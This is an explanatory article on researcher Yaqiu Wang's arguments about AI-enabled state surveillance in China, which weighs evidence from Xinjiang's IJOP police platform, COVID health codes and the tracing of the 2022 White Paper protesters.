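# Yaqiu Wang on Chinese state surveillance and AI-enabled repression

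## Who Yaqiu Wang is and what she argues

Yaqiu Wang is a researcher and advocate who works on human rights in China, especially censorship, free expression and the treatment of activists. She grew up in China and now lives in the United States. She argues that artificial intelligence makes dissent harder by letting the Chinese state process the information it already collects about people. She also cautions that the surveillance may work less well than it appears to, because censorship hides its failures.

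The Chinese Communist Party governs without competitive elections and controls the courts and the press. The government blocks foreign sites such as Google, Facebook and The New York Times. Chinese platforms remove posts on forbidden subjects, such as the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, when the army killed protesters in Beijing, and cameras record the streets. These practices predate the recent advances in AI, and Wang examines what changes once software can sort through the information collected. *Yaqiu Wang on Surveillance, Censorship, and Emerging Technologies in the PRC* (Feinberg, Wang and Patja, 2026) presents her view in full. It is a podcast interview released in April 2026 by Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. The interviewer, Michael Feinberg, is a former FBI agent who spent most of his career working against Chinese intelligence services. A few of the claims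 in the interview are his, and she agrees with them.

### Career and sources

Wang has a master's degree in international affairs from George Washington University. According to her Human Rights Watch (HRW) staff biography, *Yaqiu Wang*, she covered press freedom in China and other Asian countries for the Committee to Protect Journalists before becoming a senior China researcher at HRW. She then moved to Freedom House, a Washington organisation that rates countries' political freedom, as research director for China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Chicago Forum's *Fellowships* page lists her as a winter 2026 fellow at the University of Chicago's Forum for Free Inquiry and Expression, and Lawfare still described her as a fellow there in April.

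She has since taken another post. *Statement of Yaqiu Wang* (Wang, 2026), her testimony to a hearing held that September by senior Democrats on two congressional China bodies, lists her as a fellow of the Penn Project on the Future of U.S.-China Relations. The University of Pennsylvania project brings together younger China specialists to write papers on American policy.

Most of Wang's own research has not been about surveillance technology. Her HRW biography lists her subjects as internet censorship, free expression, the protection of civil society and women's rights, and the report it lists under her name is about employers discriminating against women under China's two-child policy. Her articles there include one on TikTok's claim to be independent of Beijing. When she describes police databases and DNA collection, she is largely reporting what HRW colleagues found. Human Rights Watch's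 *Testimony to U.S. Commission on International Religious Freedom Hearing* (2022), which she delivered, credits the findings to the organisation.

Much of that work is by Maya Wang, now HRW's deputy Asia director. In *Maya Wang*, Human Rights Watch credits her with original research on mass surveillance in China, including biometrics, AI and big data. The two women both worked at HRW for some years, so a quotation attributed only to "Wang of Human Rights Watch" could be from either woman.

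Yaqiu Wang also has personal evidence. She told USCIRF, the religious freedom commission, that she spoke as someone who "grew up under censorship" (*Hearing on China's Religious Freedom Violations*, 2022). She has to use the Chinese app WeChat to talk to people in China because the government blocks Signal and WhatsApp. Family and friends there tell her how they deal with the controls. This is good evidence that a practice exists, but not of how common it is.

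She is also an advocate who comes to the subject with commitments, including a position on American policy. She told Feinberg and colleagues that she would rather the United States than China led in technology, though the Trump administration has shaken her confidence, and that American support for human rights in China serves American security. A month earlier, in an interview published in *How to Be Chinese and Progressive in 2026* (Goldkorn, 2026), she had called for a Chinese human rights movement that does not tie its cause to national security and that raises money from the diaspora. That is compatible with her view that American support serves American security, which concerns the effects of human rights work rather than who should pay for it and on what terms.

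### From a record to an arrest

Wang describes surveillance as a series of steps that starts with collecting information. The state records what people say and do online, and cameras film them offline. In Xinjiang, the region in northwest China where most Uyghurs live, the authorities also log whom people visit and how they spend their days.

A record is of little use to the police until they can attach it to a person. China's real-name registration rule lets them do this online by tying accounts and phone numbers to a national identity document. Users may post under invented names that hide their identity from other users, but the authorities can still find out who they are. Wang treats it as settled that the government can know who wrote anything posted online.

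Biometric data can serve the same purpose offline. These are measurements of the body that can identify a person, such as face, iris, voice, gait or DNA. An image of a face works like an identity number if somebody has a database to match it against. In her 2022 testimony for Human Rights Watch, Wang said that the Xinjiang authorities keep voice samples, iris scans and DNA in searchable databases. She also described DNA collection in many towns and villages of the Tibet Autonomous Region, where the police take samples from residents, including children. The available information indicated that residents could not refuse and that the police did not need credible evidence of a crime. The American company Thermo Fisher Scientific sold DNA sequencers to the Xinjiang police, and in 2019 it announced that it would stop selling human identification technology in the region. It also sold DNA kits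 to the police in Tibet.

The government then combines the data it has collected to estimate how much of a threat each person poses. This practice, called predictive policing, flags people as likely threats before any offence is shown. The inputs can be trivial. Wang's favourite example from Xinjiang is whether someone left home by the back door instead of the front. Nobody outside the system knows how the algorithm weighs such details.

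Wang stresses that the authorities then use this data to detain and sentence people, not just to watch or question them. She says this mainly about Xinjiang, though, and it is much less firmly established for the rest of the country.

Outside evidence supports the middle of the chain. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes documents that Vanderbilt University uncovered about Geedge Networks, a company in China. Its existing products include a version of the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites, built for sale to customers. According to the documents, the firm is developing AI tools that combine a person's internet activity, location data and telecommunications records to estimate their "political risk" before they have done anything in public. This is very close to what Wang describes, but the tools are still in development, so they are not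 evidence of what the police can do today.

### What AI changed

China had cameras and censors before AI, but Wang argues that it could not process and combine the resulting material on anything like the present scale. No police force can watch all of its street footage, but face recognition can turn that footage into a list of who was there. Voice and gait recognition could extend the list to people whose faces the camera cannot see. Chinese government and company materials advertise gait recognition, though Wang told Feinberg and colleagues that she does not know how well it works. Online, AI has begun to catch the coded phrases and photographed text that people use to get around lists of banned words.

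"AI" here covers technologies from different periods. In December 2022, when chatbots had barely reached the public, Wang testified that agents in Xinjiang relied on AI to recognise faces and number plates. A researcher named Weber, quoted in Voice of America's *China’s AI surveillance tightens control and threatens global freedom, report warns*, divides the history into three stages. The first was the widespread installation of cameras. The second was software that supports predictive policing and issues alerts, such as a warning that a protest is about to start. In Weber's view, large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce and analyse language, have opened a third stage, with the Chinese model DeepSeek as an example. This timeline is more useful than a single before and after because most of what Wang says about Xinjiang belongs to the second stage.

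Wang thinks China has about one surveillance camera for every two or three people, though she called this a rough average and said that measurements differ. In a population of about 1.4 billion, that would be between 470 and 700 million cameras, a range useful only as an order of magnitude. The total is probably the wrong measure, because her argument depends on how many cameras feed a system that can recognise faces and connect them to other records.

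### Three levels of surveillance

Wang argues that the Chinese state watches some groups more closely than others. In Xinjiang, it targets all Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Turkic Muslims. Among the Han, China's ethnic majority, it mostly reserves close surveillance for people it considers troublemakers, such as dissidents and human rights activists. It also collects everyone else's online activity and knows who did what, but it does not normally follow their every move.

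The distinction helps prevent the common mistake of assuming that the best-documented practices from Xinjiang describe daily life in Shanghai. But it is a little too neat, because Tibet has no obvious place in it. Wang was among those who reported compulsory DNA collection from whole communities there, including children, which looks much more like the treatment of Xinjiang's minorities than like the basic layer.

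The scheme also reaches people outside China. Nearly everyone in China with a smartphone uses WeChat, which combines messaging, news and payments, so relatives and friends abroad have to use it too. Wang told the religious freedom commission that anyone who does so "gets sucked into" the same censorship and surveillance, and she counts herself among them.

Wang departs most clearly from the popular view on social credit, a term that covers a variety of Chinese schemes for rating people or businesses on their conduct. Feinberg compared it to an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* in which a score fixes each person's privileges, and said that people who follow Chinese policy recognise this as "the lived reality there". Wang agreed that social credit is real, but said it is less centralised than many Westerners imagine and does not factor every action into one score. Different cities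 run different systems, and some companies run their own. For the general population, it works far from perfectly. The police do track every move of dissidents, activists and Uyghurs in Xinjiang, with or without a score.

### The state behind the technology

Wang sees the root of the problem as a state that nobody can check, rather than the tools it uses. She thinks the effects of technology depend on how people design and use it and what protections surround it. In China, a person who objects to giving up a face scan cannot count on a court, because the government controls the courts. Suing the government counts as resistance and can lead to harassment or prison. Newspapers cannot report on abuses, and voters cannot punish them. Wang agreed with Feinberg that if AI disappeared tomorrow, the Chinese government would not respect human rights any more than it does now, and would only be less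 efficient at suppressing people.

She holds American companies to the same standard. They also collect enormous amounts of data with little transparency, and she wants them regulated. But she thinks Americans can still push back against their government, and that Washington has much less control over its AI companies than Beijing has over Chinese ones.

The technology also matters to Wang's argument that AI makes dissent harder. A government that can pick one face out of a crowd in seconds can do things that an equally ruthless government with paper files could not. Wang seems to think AI makes a government better able to do what it already wants to do. Her policy proposals support this reading, since they concern the tools themselves. In *Supporting Activists against CCP Repression* (Wang 2024), her testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Freedom House, she asked Congress to penalise Chinese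 firms that knowingly supply surveillance systems for repression in places like Xinjiang, and to fund tools that help people in China get past censorship.

### Does an unchecked state have an advantage in AI?

In the Lawfare interview, Feinberg raised a claim that often accompanies this argument. He said authoritarian states have "a real advantage" in building AI, because AI systems learn from data and a government with few legal limits on surveillance can gather more of it. Wang called this "absolutely true". She said the Chinese state can collect data on anyone's face, gait, iris or voice, and meets far less resistance than a democracy would.

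Her reasons show that China can collect more data, but they don't establish that the extra data yields better AI. It plausibly does for some systems. Face-matching software generally improves with more faces to learn from, and a police force with a national collection of identity photographs and many cameras has plenty. Neither speaker pointed to a measurement of the effect.

The argument is weaker for language because a model needs examples of forbidden speech to recognise it, and censors have been removing those examples from the Chinese internet for years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, treats politically biased data as a real constraint on automated censorship. Academic studies that simulated adding extra data found that it did not make up for the bias. Paying foreigners to write the missing material is not an easy solution either, because decoding Chinese users'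 slang and coded jokes takes deep familiarity with the culture.

Wang made part of this counterargument herself a month before the interview. In *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (2026), she explained that China's 2023 rules on generative AI in practice force developers to exclude politically sensitive data from training. So although the state can collect any data, it bars its own companies from training on some of it.

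So the advantage probably holds for recognising bodies and tracking movements, but it is doubtful for systems that work with language, because footage from a street camera does little to teach a chatbot to reason or write. The same article by Wang opens with an allegation from February 2026. The American company Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms had used fraudulent accounts to extract answers from its models on a huge scale to train their own. Wang told Feinberg that she could not judge how far this was illegitimate. If the allegation is right, though, those companies needed the output of a better model, which domestic surveillance could not have given them.

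## Xinjiang: policing by data

Wang's claim that the Chinese authorities detain people based on collected data rests mainly on what has happened in Xinjiang. Since late 2016 the government has run a harsh security campaign there against Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. Officials sent large numbers of them to "political education" camps without trial, and by 2019 credible estimates of the number held were as high as one million. Police used a computer system to help choose whom to send. Enough material about that system has leaked to check much of what Wang says about it.

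### Data doors, cameras and DNA

In her written statement to the US religious freedom commission, *Testimony of Yaqiu Wang* (2022), Wang described checkpoints with "data doors", which take identifying information from people's phones without their knowledge as they walk through. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) reports that the doors collect the MAC address, which identifies a device on a network, and the IMEI number, which identifies the handset, but not messages or photographs. The two numbers are enough to log where and when a particular phone passed. To see what is on a phone, the police take it and plug it in. One former resident said they did this to his phone at a traffic stop, and to his wife's a few days later while she waited at a petrol station.

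The face and number-plate recognition that Wang mentioned works in much the same way, by recording sightings under people's names. Since July 2016, for example, drivers in Xinjiang have had to swipe an identity card before filling up at a petrol station, while a camera reads the plate. If the driver is not the registered owner, the police can receive an alert.

Human Rights Watch reports that the authorities collected DNA, fingerprints, iris scans and blood types from all residents aged 12 to 65, and voice samples from passport applicants, to fill the biometric databases Wang described. The police can link all of this data to a person's identity number. Thermo Fisher promised to stop selling identification technology in Xinjiang only after press coverage, and the promise did not extend to Tibet. Wang connected the mass DNA collection in Tibet with a drive to put police in every village.

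At the hearing itself, according to the USCIRF transcript, she left out the data doors and the police app and talked more about American companies. When the chair asked how to stop them from being complicit, she cited Apple, which had removed hundreds of VPNs (tools for getting past China's internet blocks) from its Chinese app store. She added that Apple stores Chinese users' data in a centre the government co-owns, giving officials easy access. The chair also asked how the Party sees religion, and she replied that "the key is control". In her view, the government cannot tolerate believers whose first allegiance is to God or the Dalai Lama. If she is right, that helps explain why a police system would treat unlicensed study of the Quran as a security matter.

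### Inside the police app

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) pools data on Xinjiang's residents and flags people for investigation. A subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor, supplies the platform. The data come from cameras, checkpoints, "wifi sniffers" that log nearby phones and computers, visitor records at housing compounds, electricity meters and apparently parcel deliveries. Officials add more by hand during home visits.

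Police and other officials communicate with the IJOP through a phone app. Most of what outsiders know about the platform comes from a copy of the app that Human Rights Watch obtained in early 2018. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered it to find out what screens it can display and what its code does with the answers. Maya Wang researched and wrote the resulting report, and Seamus Tuohy, the organisation's information security director, guided the technical work. Yaqiu Wang relies on the report for most of her examples.

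The researchers had no password, so they never logged in or saw live data. They rebuilt some of the screens, read the source code for others, and showed the screenshots to a person who knew the app and recognised it. This is good evidence of what officers had to enter and which alerts they could receive in the November 2017 version, but it does not show how often any alert went out. Some of the code may also have been inoperable. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used face recognition from the Chinese company Face++, then corrected this after confirming that the Face++ code did not work.

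Officers used the app to record a person's height to the centimetre, blood type, political affiliation, car, bank account and relatives. They had to note whether the person used any of 51 "suspicious" internet tools, among them WhatsApp, Skype and many VPNs. The app also listed 36 "person types" for special attention. Some would interest any police force, such as people who knew how to make explosives. Others included unofficial imams, people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", people who had given up their smartphones, and households that used an abnormal amount of electricity.

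The IJOP also sends officers "investigative missions", instructions to look into a particular person, vehicle or event and report back. A person can come under investigation just because a relative has a new phone number or left the country three days ago.

Outsiders cannot inspect the algorithm that, according to Wang, determines who is a threat, but the part of the system that Human Rights Watch could see looked fairly crude. Much of it seemed to consist of simple rules, such as investigating any driver who is not the car's registered owner. The researchers could not tell how far the central system also used more advanced analysis. Recognition software supplies many of the sightings, but what Wang calls prediction may be little more than a list of rules and an official's opinion. The documented IJOP is therefore weaker evidence for the power of AI than she suggests.

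### When a phone goes off the network

Wang gives the example of a villager whose phone the IJOP can no longer track. The system sends the phone number to an officer's app with an instruction to investigate. The officer asks why the signal was lost, picks a reason from a menu, and records whether the villager seems suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. The answers go back to the IJOP.

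An official who did this work told Human Rights Watch in mid-2019 that, in the early days, the village committee and the police took into custody anyone the evaluators marked as suspicious. Later the evaluators rarely marked anyone. They asked leading questions, such as whether the villager had been working in the fields for the last few days, and filled in the form once he said yes. The official said there were too many tasks to do any of them seriously, and everyone wanted to leave.

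*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), describes a different problem. Early versions of the IJOP misidentified some people and wrongly classed others as high risk, yet the police had orders to follow it without question. The two accounts are compatible, since officials can obey a system on paper while putting very little effort into the checks. But what happened to a villager would then depend a good deal on when the alert came and who answered it.

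The system can also recognise flagged people at checkpoints, where officers may be told to collect information, hold them for questioning or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim had moved about freely for a week after leaving police detention. Then an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and the police told him to keep away from public places. When he protested that he had been able to go anywhere the week before, an officer said they updated the list every day.

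### The back door and the weights

Wang's back-door example is weaker. She describes it as a sudden change of habit, which makes it sound as if a sensor detected a break in routine.

Number 14 of the app's 36 person types, as Human Rights Watch translates it, is a person who does not socialise with neighbours, seldom uses the front door and acts suspiciously. An officer picks the type from a menu, and somebody has to have noticed or reported the behaviour. Wang is right that the police count seldom using the front door against people, though the type combines that habit with two other complaints. The report contains no evidence that machines monitor the doors.

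Her other example is that the government becomes suspicious if someone buys weights online, because the buyer may be training to join a rebel group. Buying weights is not among the 36 types, though the report does say that officials on home visits typically ask whether residents own exercise equipment. The apparent link to parcel deliveries means the police might learn of an online purchase, but it doesn't show that they treat one as a warning sign. Wang was speaking from memory in a podcast, and neither slip changes the general picture, but both make the surveillance sound more automatic than the evidence shows.

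### The Aksu list

The best evidence that the IJOP led to people being sent to camps is a spreadsheet entitled "List of IJOP Trainees", which names more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in western Xinjiang. Reverse-engineering the app could not establish that connection. An anonymous source in the region passed the spreadsheet to Radio Free Asia, which gave it to Human Rights Watch in 2020. It lists each person's date of detention and, usually in a sentence or two, why the IJOP had flagged them.

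The most complete entry is for a woman whom Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang’s Muslims* (2020) calls Ms. T. The IJOP flagged her for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number in March 2017, and the entry gives their length to the second. The researchers called the number and reached her sister, who said the police had interrogated Ms. T around the recorded date and asked about her sister abroad.

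Officials sent other people to the camps for studying the Quran without permission, using the file-sharing app Zapya, or repeatedly switching off their phones. One man had studied the Quran in the mid-1980s, and another had not paid rent on his land. Some entries give the reason as being generally untrustworthy or born after the 1980s. Officials cited terrorism or extremism for about a tenth of the people listed, but did not allege that any of them had committed, supported or plotted violence. About four in five of that group were there because of a relative who had downloaded or shared forbidden material or whom the police had already detained.

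Human Rights Watch made a serious effort to authenticate the list. Uyghurs abroad recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives. The researchers found 14 of the list's 27 Chinese mobile numbers on WeChat, and most of these accounts had names, photographs and locations that suggested their owners were Uyghurs from Aksu. Two outside experts judged the list genuine. A search of the court database for 20 people with recorded crimes found no verdicts, but the database is far from complete. The organisation withheld the exact location and blurred some of the numbers to protect the source, so other researchers cannot fully repeat the analysis.

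The list is strong evidence that officials used IJOP flags in deciding whom to detain, but much weaker evidence of why they chose these people. The official who spoke in 2019 said that every locality eventually had arrest quotas, and that he and his colleagues picked up drunkards, brawlers and lazy people more or less at random and accused them of extremism. Some of the reasons in the spreadsheet may therefore be after-the-fact excuses. Human Rights Watch is also confident that everyone on the list is Uyghur, although about a fifth of the people in the area are not, and most of the criteria in the app don't mention ethnicity or religion. This suggests human choice, or rules that nobody outside has seen.

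A list of detainees also leaves out everyone whom the system flagged but the police let go. A leaked police bulletin gives the number of people flagged as well as the number detained. It is one of the China Cables, documents that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) describes in *About the China Cables Investigation*. According to the translation in Inkyfada's *China Cables IJOP Daily Bulletin 14* (2019), the IJOP flagged 24,412 people in four prefectures of southern Xinjiang between 19 and 25 June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706. The Irish Times' *China Cables* adds that officials put 2,096 under preventative surveillance.

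So about two-thirds of those flagged lost their liberty. (The figures for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than the stated total, too few to matter.) The rate varied widely between prefectures. Officials in Hotan sent 75 per cent of the people flagged there to the camps, while officials in Kezhou sent 28 per cent. The two groups may have differed, but a gap that wide suggests that local officials decided much of the outcome.

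The figures also qualify Wang's statement that the authorities "detain you, they sentence you" on the basis of such data. Detention is well documented, but police and other administrators sent most of these people to camps without a court sentencing them.

### The counter-terrorism defence

The Chinese government says all this prevents terrorism. According to ICIJ, China's embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news" and said the government had set up vocational training centres to stop terrorist attacks. In a March 2019 policy paper, the government claimed to have arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in Xinjiang since 2014. Officials also say their systems target criminals "with precision".

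Wang told Feinberg and colleagues that Uyghurs had carried out real terrorist attacks on Han Chinese, and that people need to recognise this as well as the government's "completely disproportionate" response. She mentioned the violence of 2009, when riots broke out in Urumqi, the regional capital, and attacks at a railway station in Xinjiang in 2012. The station attacks were actually in 2014, at Kunming in southwest China in March and at Urumqi in April, followed by a bombing at an Urumqi market in May. The later dates slightly strengthen the government's case for its crackdown, because they put the worst of the violence closer to it. It is hard to establish how far foreign groups were involved, because the government controls nearly all information about the attacks.

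In the week covered by the bulletin, most of the people the IJOP flagged went into custody. A defender of the system could fairly say that any effort to prevent attacks will flag many innocent people, and that the follow-up visits exist to clear them. That defence would be reasonable if the visits had cleared most of those flagged. The Aksu list is just as damaging, because officials did not connect anyone on it to an act of violence, even in the cases labelled as terrorism or extremism. Wang seems right that the response was disproportionate, and that judgement does not depend on playing down the attacks.

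### Newer systems and newer evidence

The most detailed evidence on the IJOP covers 2016 to 2019. By the end of that period, officials were using its data for other purposes, including vetting applicants for police jobs and choosing politically reliable Uyghurs for factory work elsewhere in China. The company that built the IJOP also won a nearly $43 million contract for a similar platform in Yinchuan, according to a January 2020 procurement document. Yinchuan is the capital of Ningxia, the region with China's highest concentration of Hui Muslims. Human Rights Watch could not establish how police there use the platform.

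Chinese commercial AI models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly because so few people use these languages that companies have little reason to invest in them. Ryan and colleagues found that the state is now paying for the work instead. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University of China in Beijing that develops large language models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. Its stated aim is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would collect text, pictures and video from social media, work out what people feel about a subject and give early warning of trouble. The laboratory says the same tools would suit countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey.

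For this part of their work, the ASPI researchers read laboratory websites, official documents and procurement notices. They call the evidence "necessarily partial", and it shows what the state wants and funds much better than what the police can do, because laboratories seeking government money have a strong incentive to promise a lot. The report is also not wholly separate from the earlier research, since Maya Wang was one of its outside reviewers. If the models work, though, they would fill a gap in China's automated censorship, which cannot yet filter some languages that millions of people post in.

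There is little evidence from 2026 on police methods. *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026), an interview published by Global Issues in March, advises activists to keep a small digital footprint and discuss sensitive matters in person, but warns that these precautions offer little protection in Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026* (2026), which covers the events of 2025, estimates that several hundred thousand Uyghurs are still unjustly imprisoned. Since 2022 the government has let some Uyghurs living abroad visit the region, but it restricts their movements and makes them take part in propaganda events, so their visits reveal little about how the police now work.

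## COVID health codes, protesters and how well surveillance works

During the pandemic, local governments across China ran a health code system that covered almost everyone, whereas the police in Xinjiang had built theirs to watch the region's minorities. People had a green, yellow or red code on their phones that determined where they could go. At one point the system monitored more than 900 million people, according to Qi Chen in *Building a Panopticon Through Nodal Governance*. Wang's doubts about how well Chinese surveillance works come largely from this period, because people she knows got around the code.

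### How the health code worked

On 4 February 2020, officials in a district of Hangzhou, where the technology company Alibaba is based, called in software engineers to build one of the first health codes, and two days later employees of local firms were testing it. Tencent, which owns WeChat, had a version running in Shenzhen by 9 February. Patricia Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* traces both codes to software the companies already used to manage their own staff. Most people opened the code inside WeChat or the payment app Alipay, which linked it to their national identity number.

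A green code let people move freely. Yellow meant a week of self-isolation and red meant two weeks of quarantine, and people with either colour had to test negative several times before they could get back to green. No law required anyone to install the app, but shopping malls, stations and hospitals asked for a green code at the door, so few people could do without one.

*China's COVID Apps* (Zhong, 2022) describes where the health codes' data came from. Users entered where they had been over the previous 14 days, the three state telecoms companies supplied locations from their base stations, and the National Health Commission supplied test and vaccination records. People also scanned a QR code at the entrance to important venues, which recorded the visit. Local governments added their own data, such as where confirmed cases were concentrated.

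Local authorities set the rules, so the system varied from place to place. Provinces, cities and sometimes single districts had their own apps, many of which did not recognise each other's codes, and people complained of "one person, six codes". A data official in Hangzhou blamed this on local departments that would not share their data because holding it gave them power. In Suzhou, officials had engineers change the software so that they could mark the city's 8 million migrants as "provisionally safe" and easily withdraw that status. In 2022, a Chinese news outlet tried to work out what turned a code yellow and found no clear rule that applied across different places.

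The health codes were fairly simple software. The Los Angeles Times' *China’s COVID health apps being used for social and political control* explains that a positive test turned a code red, and being in the same place as someone who tested positive turned it yellow. Beijing used face recognition when people registered, and some versions calculated a risk score from pooled data, but sorting people into three colours did not take advanced AI. The code was powerful because it was linked to an identity number and someone checked it at the door.

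### Red codes for bank customers in Henan

On 18 April 2022 four rural banks in Henan, a province in central China, shut their online systems, supposedly for an upgrade, and customers could no longer withdraw their savings. Police were investigating a financial crime involving one of the banks' shareholders. In late May hundreds of customers protested outside the banking regulator in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital. In June more customers set out for the city.

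For *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app*, Chang and Luo (2022) spoke to several customers who had left home with green codes and saw them turn red when they scanned in at Zhengzhou's main railway station. Two said they ended up at a local school, where the police told them to go home. Officially, the city had no risk areas at the time. Other customers' codes also turned red after they scanned Zhengzhou venue codes from home.

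A city hotline employee blamed a database error. After an outcry on social media and in the national press, Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities investigated and published their findings within a week. They counted 1,317 bank customers with red codes, of whom 446 had travelled to Henan and 871 were elsewhere. According to China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal*, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, who ran a department of the city's epidemic command centre, had ordered the codes turned red, and two other officials and a manager at a city data company carried out the order. Feng was also a senior member of the city's Party commission for political and legal affairs, which oversees the police and courts. He lost his posts, Zhang Linlin was demoted, and the other three got demerits.

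The inquiry did not explain how the officials obtained the names of the banks' customers. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* quotes a Shanghai lawyer who said that the officials had been punished only within the Party and that their legal liability was still open. One woman in Zhengzhou told Sixth Tone, a state-owned English-language outlet, that the codes of four relatives registered in her household had also turned red. This suggests that somebody combined the banks' lists with household records.

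A national health official then said health codes were only for epidemic control, China Daily reported. But in early July nine customers in different provinces found their codes red again, just as about 400 planned to go to Zhengzhou, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). The city's data bureau blamed technical problems during an upgrade. That may be true, but customers said their codes turned green as soon as they rang the city hotline. Several thousand people still gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch that summer, where police and men in white shirts beat many of them.

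Human Rights Watch's well-known comment on the Henan case came from Maya Wang, not Yaqiu Wang. But the case fits Yaqiu Wang's view that an unchecked state matters more than its tools, because the officials relied on a list of names and their power to change the colour of people's health codes rather than on any prediction.

The human rights lawyer Wang Yu suspected similar treatment. In March 2022 her code turned yellow the day after she arrived in Datong to advise on cases. She argued for hours and showed three negative tests before an official on the phone offered to change it, and ten minutes later it was green. From August, two months before a Party congress, her Beijing code kept turning red or freezing, so she left the capital for her parents' home. Beijing's police did not answer the Los Angeles Times' questions. A faulty app could explain the second episode, but the first shows how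 easily an official could overrule the software.

### People who sought redress

Yaqiu Wang's own pandemic research, which Human Rights Watch published in January 2021, was about people who blamed the government for deaths and suffering in the first outbreak. Zhang Hai's father had gone into a Wuhan hospital with a broken leg, caught the virus there and died. After Zhang sued the city government, minders followed him in the street and the police threatened to detain him. Yang Min, whose 24-year-old daughter also died after catching the virus in hospital, protested in public until community officials locked the gates of her housing compound to keep her in. A man the organisation calls Li Yi asked activists and lawyers on WeChat about suing over his mother's death. The police summoned him repeatedly and made him drop the case.

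Activists, lawyers and journalists told Human Rights Watch they believed fewer people were speaking out than after the Sichuan earthquake and the poisoned milk scandal of 2008, or the chemical explosion in Tianjin in 2015. Activists and lawyers who had helped the families said the police could now step in earlier, because surveillance had grown and apps such as WeChat offered almost no anonymity. Wang suggested in Inter Press Service's *Q&A* (2021) that self-censorship might do more harm than the punishments, since people who know the risks often don't complain at all.

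Interviews like these are good evidence of what the police did to particular people, and experienced activists are well placed to notice if officers arrive sooner than they used to. But the interviews can't establish how much of the change surveillance caused. The comparison with 2008 and 2015 rests on impressions, not a count of complaints. Human Rights Watch itself lists other causes, including censorship, longer prison sentences, the repression of civil society groups and the difficulty of proving officials at fault. Justice officials also ordered lawyers across the country not to advise the families. Zhang and Yang had complained openly. Of the cases described here, only Li's looks like one where the police could have learned of a plan from private messages, and even there the source of their information is unknown.

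Wang accepted that the controls appeared to have contained the virus. In Human Rights Watch's *China's Covid Success Story is Also a Human Rights Tragedy*, an opinion article from the same month, she wrote that more than 400,000 people had died in the United States, while China's daily cases, by the government's own count, had fallen to single digits by April 2020. She objected to the suffering the controls caused, including that of a man with kidney disease who jumped from his balcony because he could not get dialysis. The fall in cases is weak evidence of the health code's effect, because the authorities had sealed off Wuhan before the code existed.

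### Tracing the White Paper protesters

In November 2022 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi killed at least ten people, reportedly because COVID barriers kept them from escaping. Thousands of people in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities protested against the COVID controls, and some called for an end to Communist Party rule. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper, which gave the White Paper protests their name. Human Rights Watch's *The Legacy of the White Paper Protests* (2025) calls them the largest nationwide demonstrations since 1989.

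The Indian newspaper Deccan Herald described how the police found protesters. A man in his twenties named Zhang went to a Beijing protest in a balaclava and goggles, and changed his jacket in some bushes to lose the men he thought were following him. The police called the next day and said his phone had been in the area. Twenty minutes later three officers knocked at his door, though he had not told them where he lived. The police use small boxes with antennas that imitate a mobile phone mast and record every phone that passes. Real-name registration then links each phone to its owner. Another protester had taken off his medical mask for a while. Two days later an officer told him that face recognition had identified him and that he would get no second chance.

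The police told both men how they had been found, but the police have good reason to make their technology sound infallible. Officers also used informants. Still, Zhang's case is hard to explain without phone data, because he had covered his face and shaken off his pursuers.

Thousands of people gathered despite the surveillance, but the police used it to reach many of them afterwards. Most of those traced got off with a warning and a pledge not to protest again. Many deleted foreign apps such as Telegram, and Zhang thought it would now be very difficult to mobilise people. Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities had harassed or detained dozens of people, including Cao Zhixin, a 26-year-old editor who had attended a riverside vigil for the victims of the fire. Police formally arrested her and three others for "picking quarrels and provoking trouble", which carries up to five years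 in prison. Wang said young people were "paying a heavy price" for speaking out, and that the crackdown showed how much the government feared them. Three years later, in *China's 'White Paper' Protests* (2025), Chinese Human Rights Defenders was still calling for the release of jailed protesters.

Within days of the protests, the government lifted most of the restrictions. It had already begun to ease them, and Human Rights Watch concludes that the protests sped this up. Some of the tools outlasted the restrictions. The city of Wuxi publicly deleted a billion pieces of health code data in March 2023, but Thornton found that few places did the same. Guangdong province largely replaced its health code with a residence code that people use to enter libraries, museums and hospitals.

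Wang told Feinberg and colleagues that AI is making censorship harder, but not impossible, to evade, and she gave the protesters' blank sheets of paper as an example. The sheets had no words to forbid, but everybody understood them. In her view, censorship gave the paper its meaning, because people who know how much they cannot say will read a blank page as criticism of the government.

This argument is convincing for software that looks for forbidden words, but less so for surveillance, because a phone tracker records whoever is there, whatever their placard says. The censors also caught up, and a WeChat account disappeared for good after merely posting a picture of a blank sheet.

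### What evasion of the health code shows

Near the end of the same interview, Wang said that outsiders don't know how well China's surveillance works. During the pandemic, relatives and friends in China had told her how they got round the health code, so that the government did not know they had been to a particular shop or an off-limits city. They could see that the system did not work as the government claimed, but censorship kept them from saying so publicly. She pointed out that civil society groups in New York criticise the city's surveillance for not working, while Chinese media cannot run that kind of story. She concluded that the Chinese government is losing "critical information" too.

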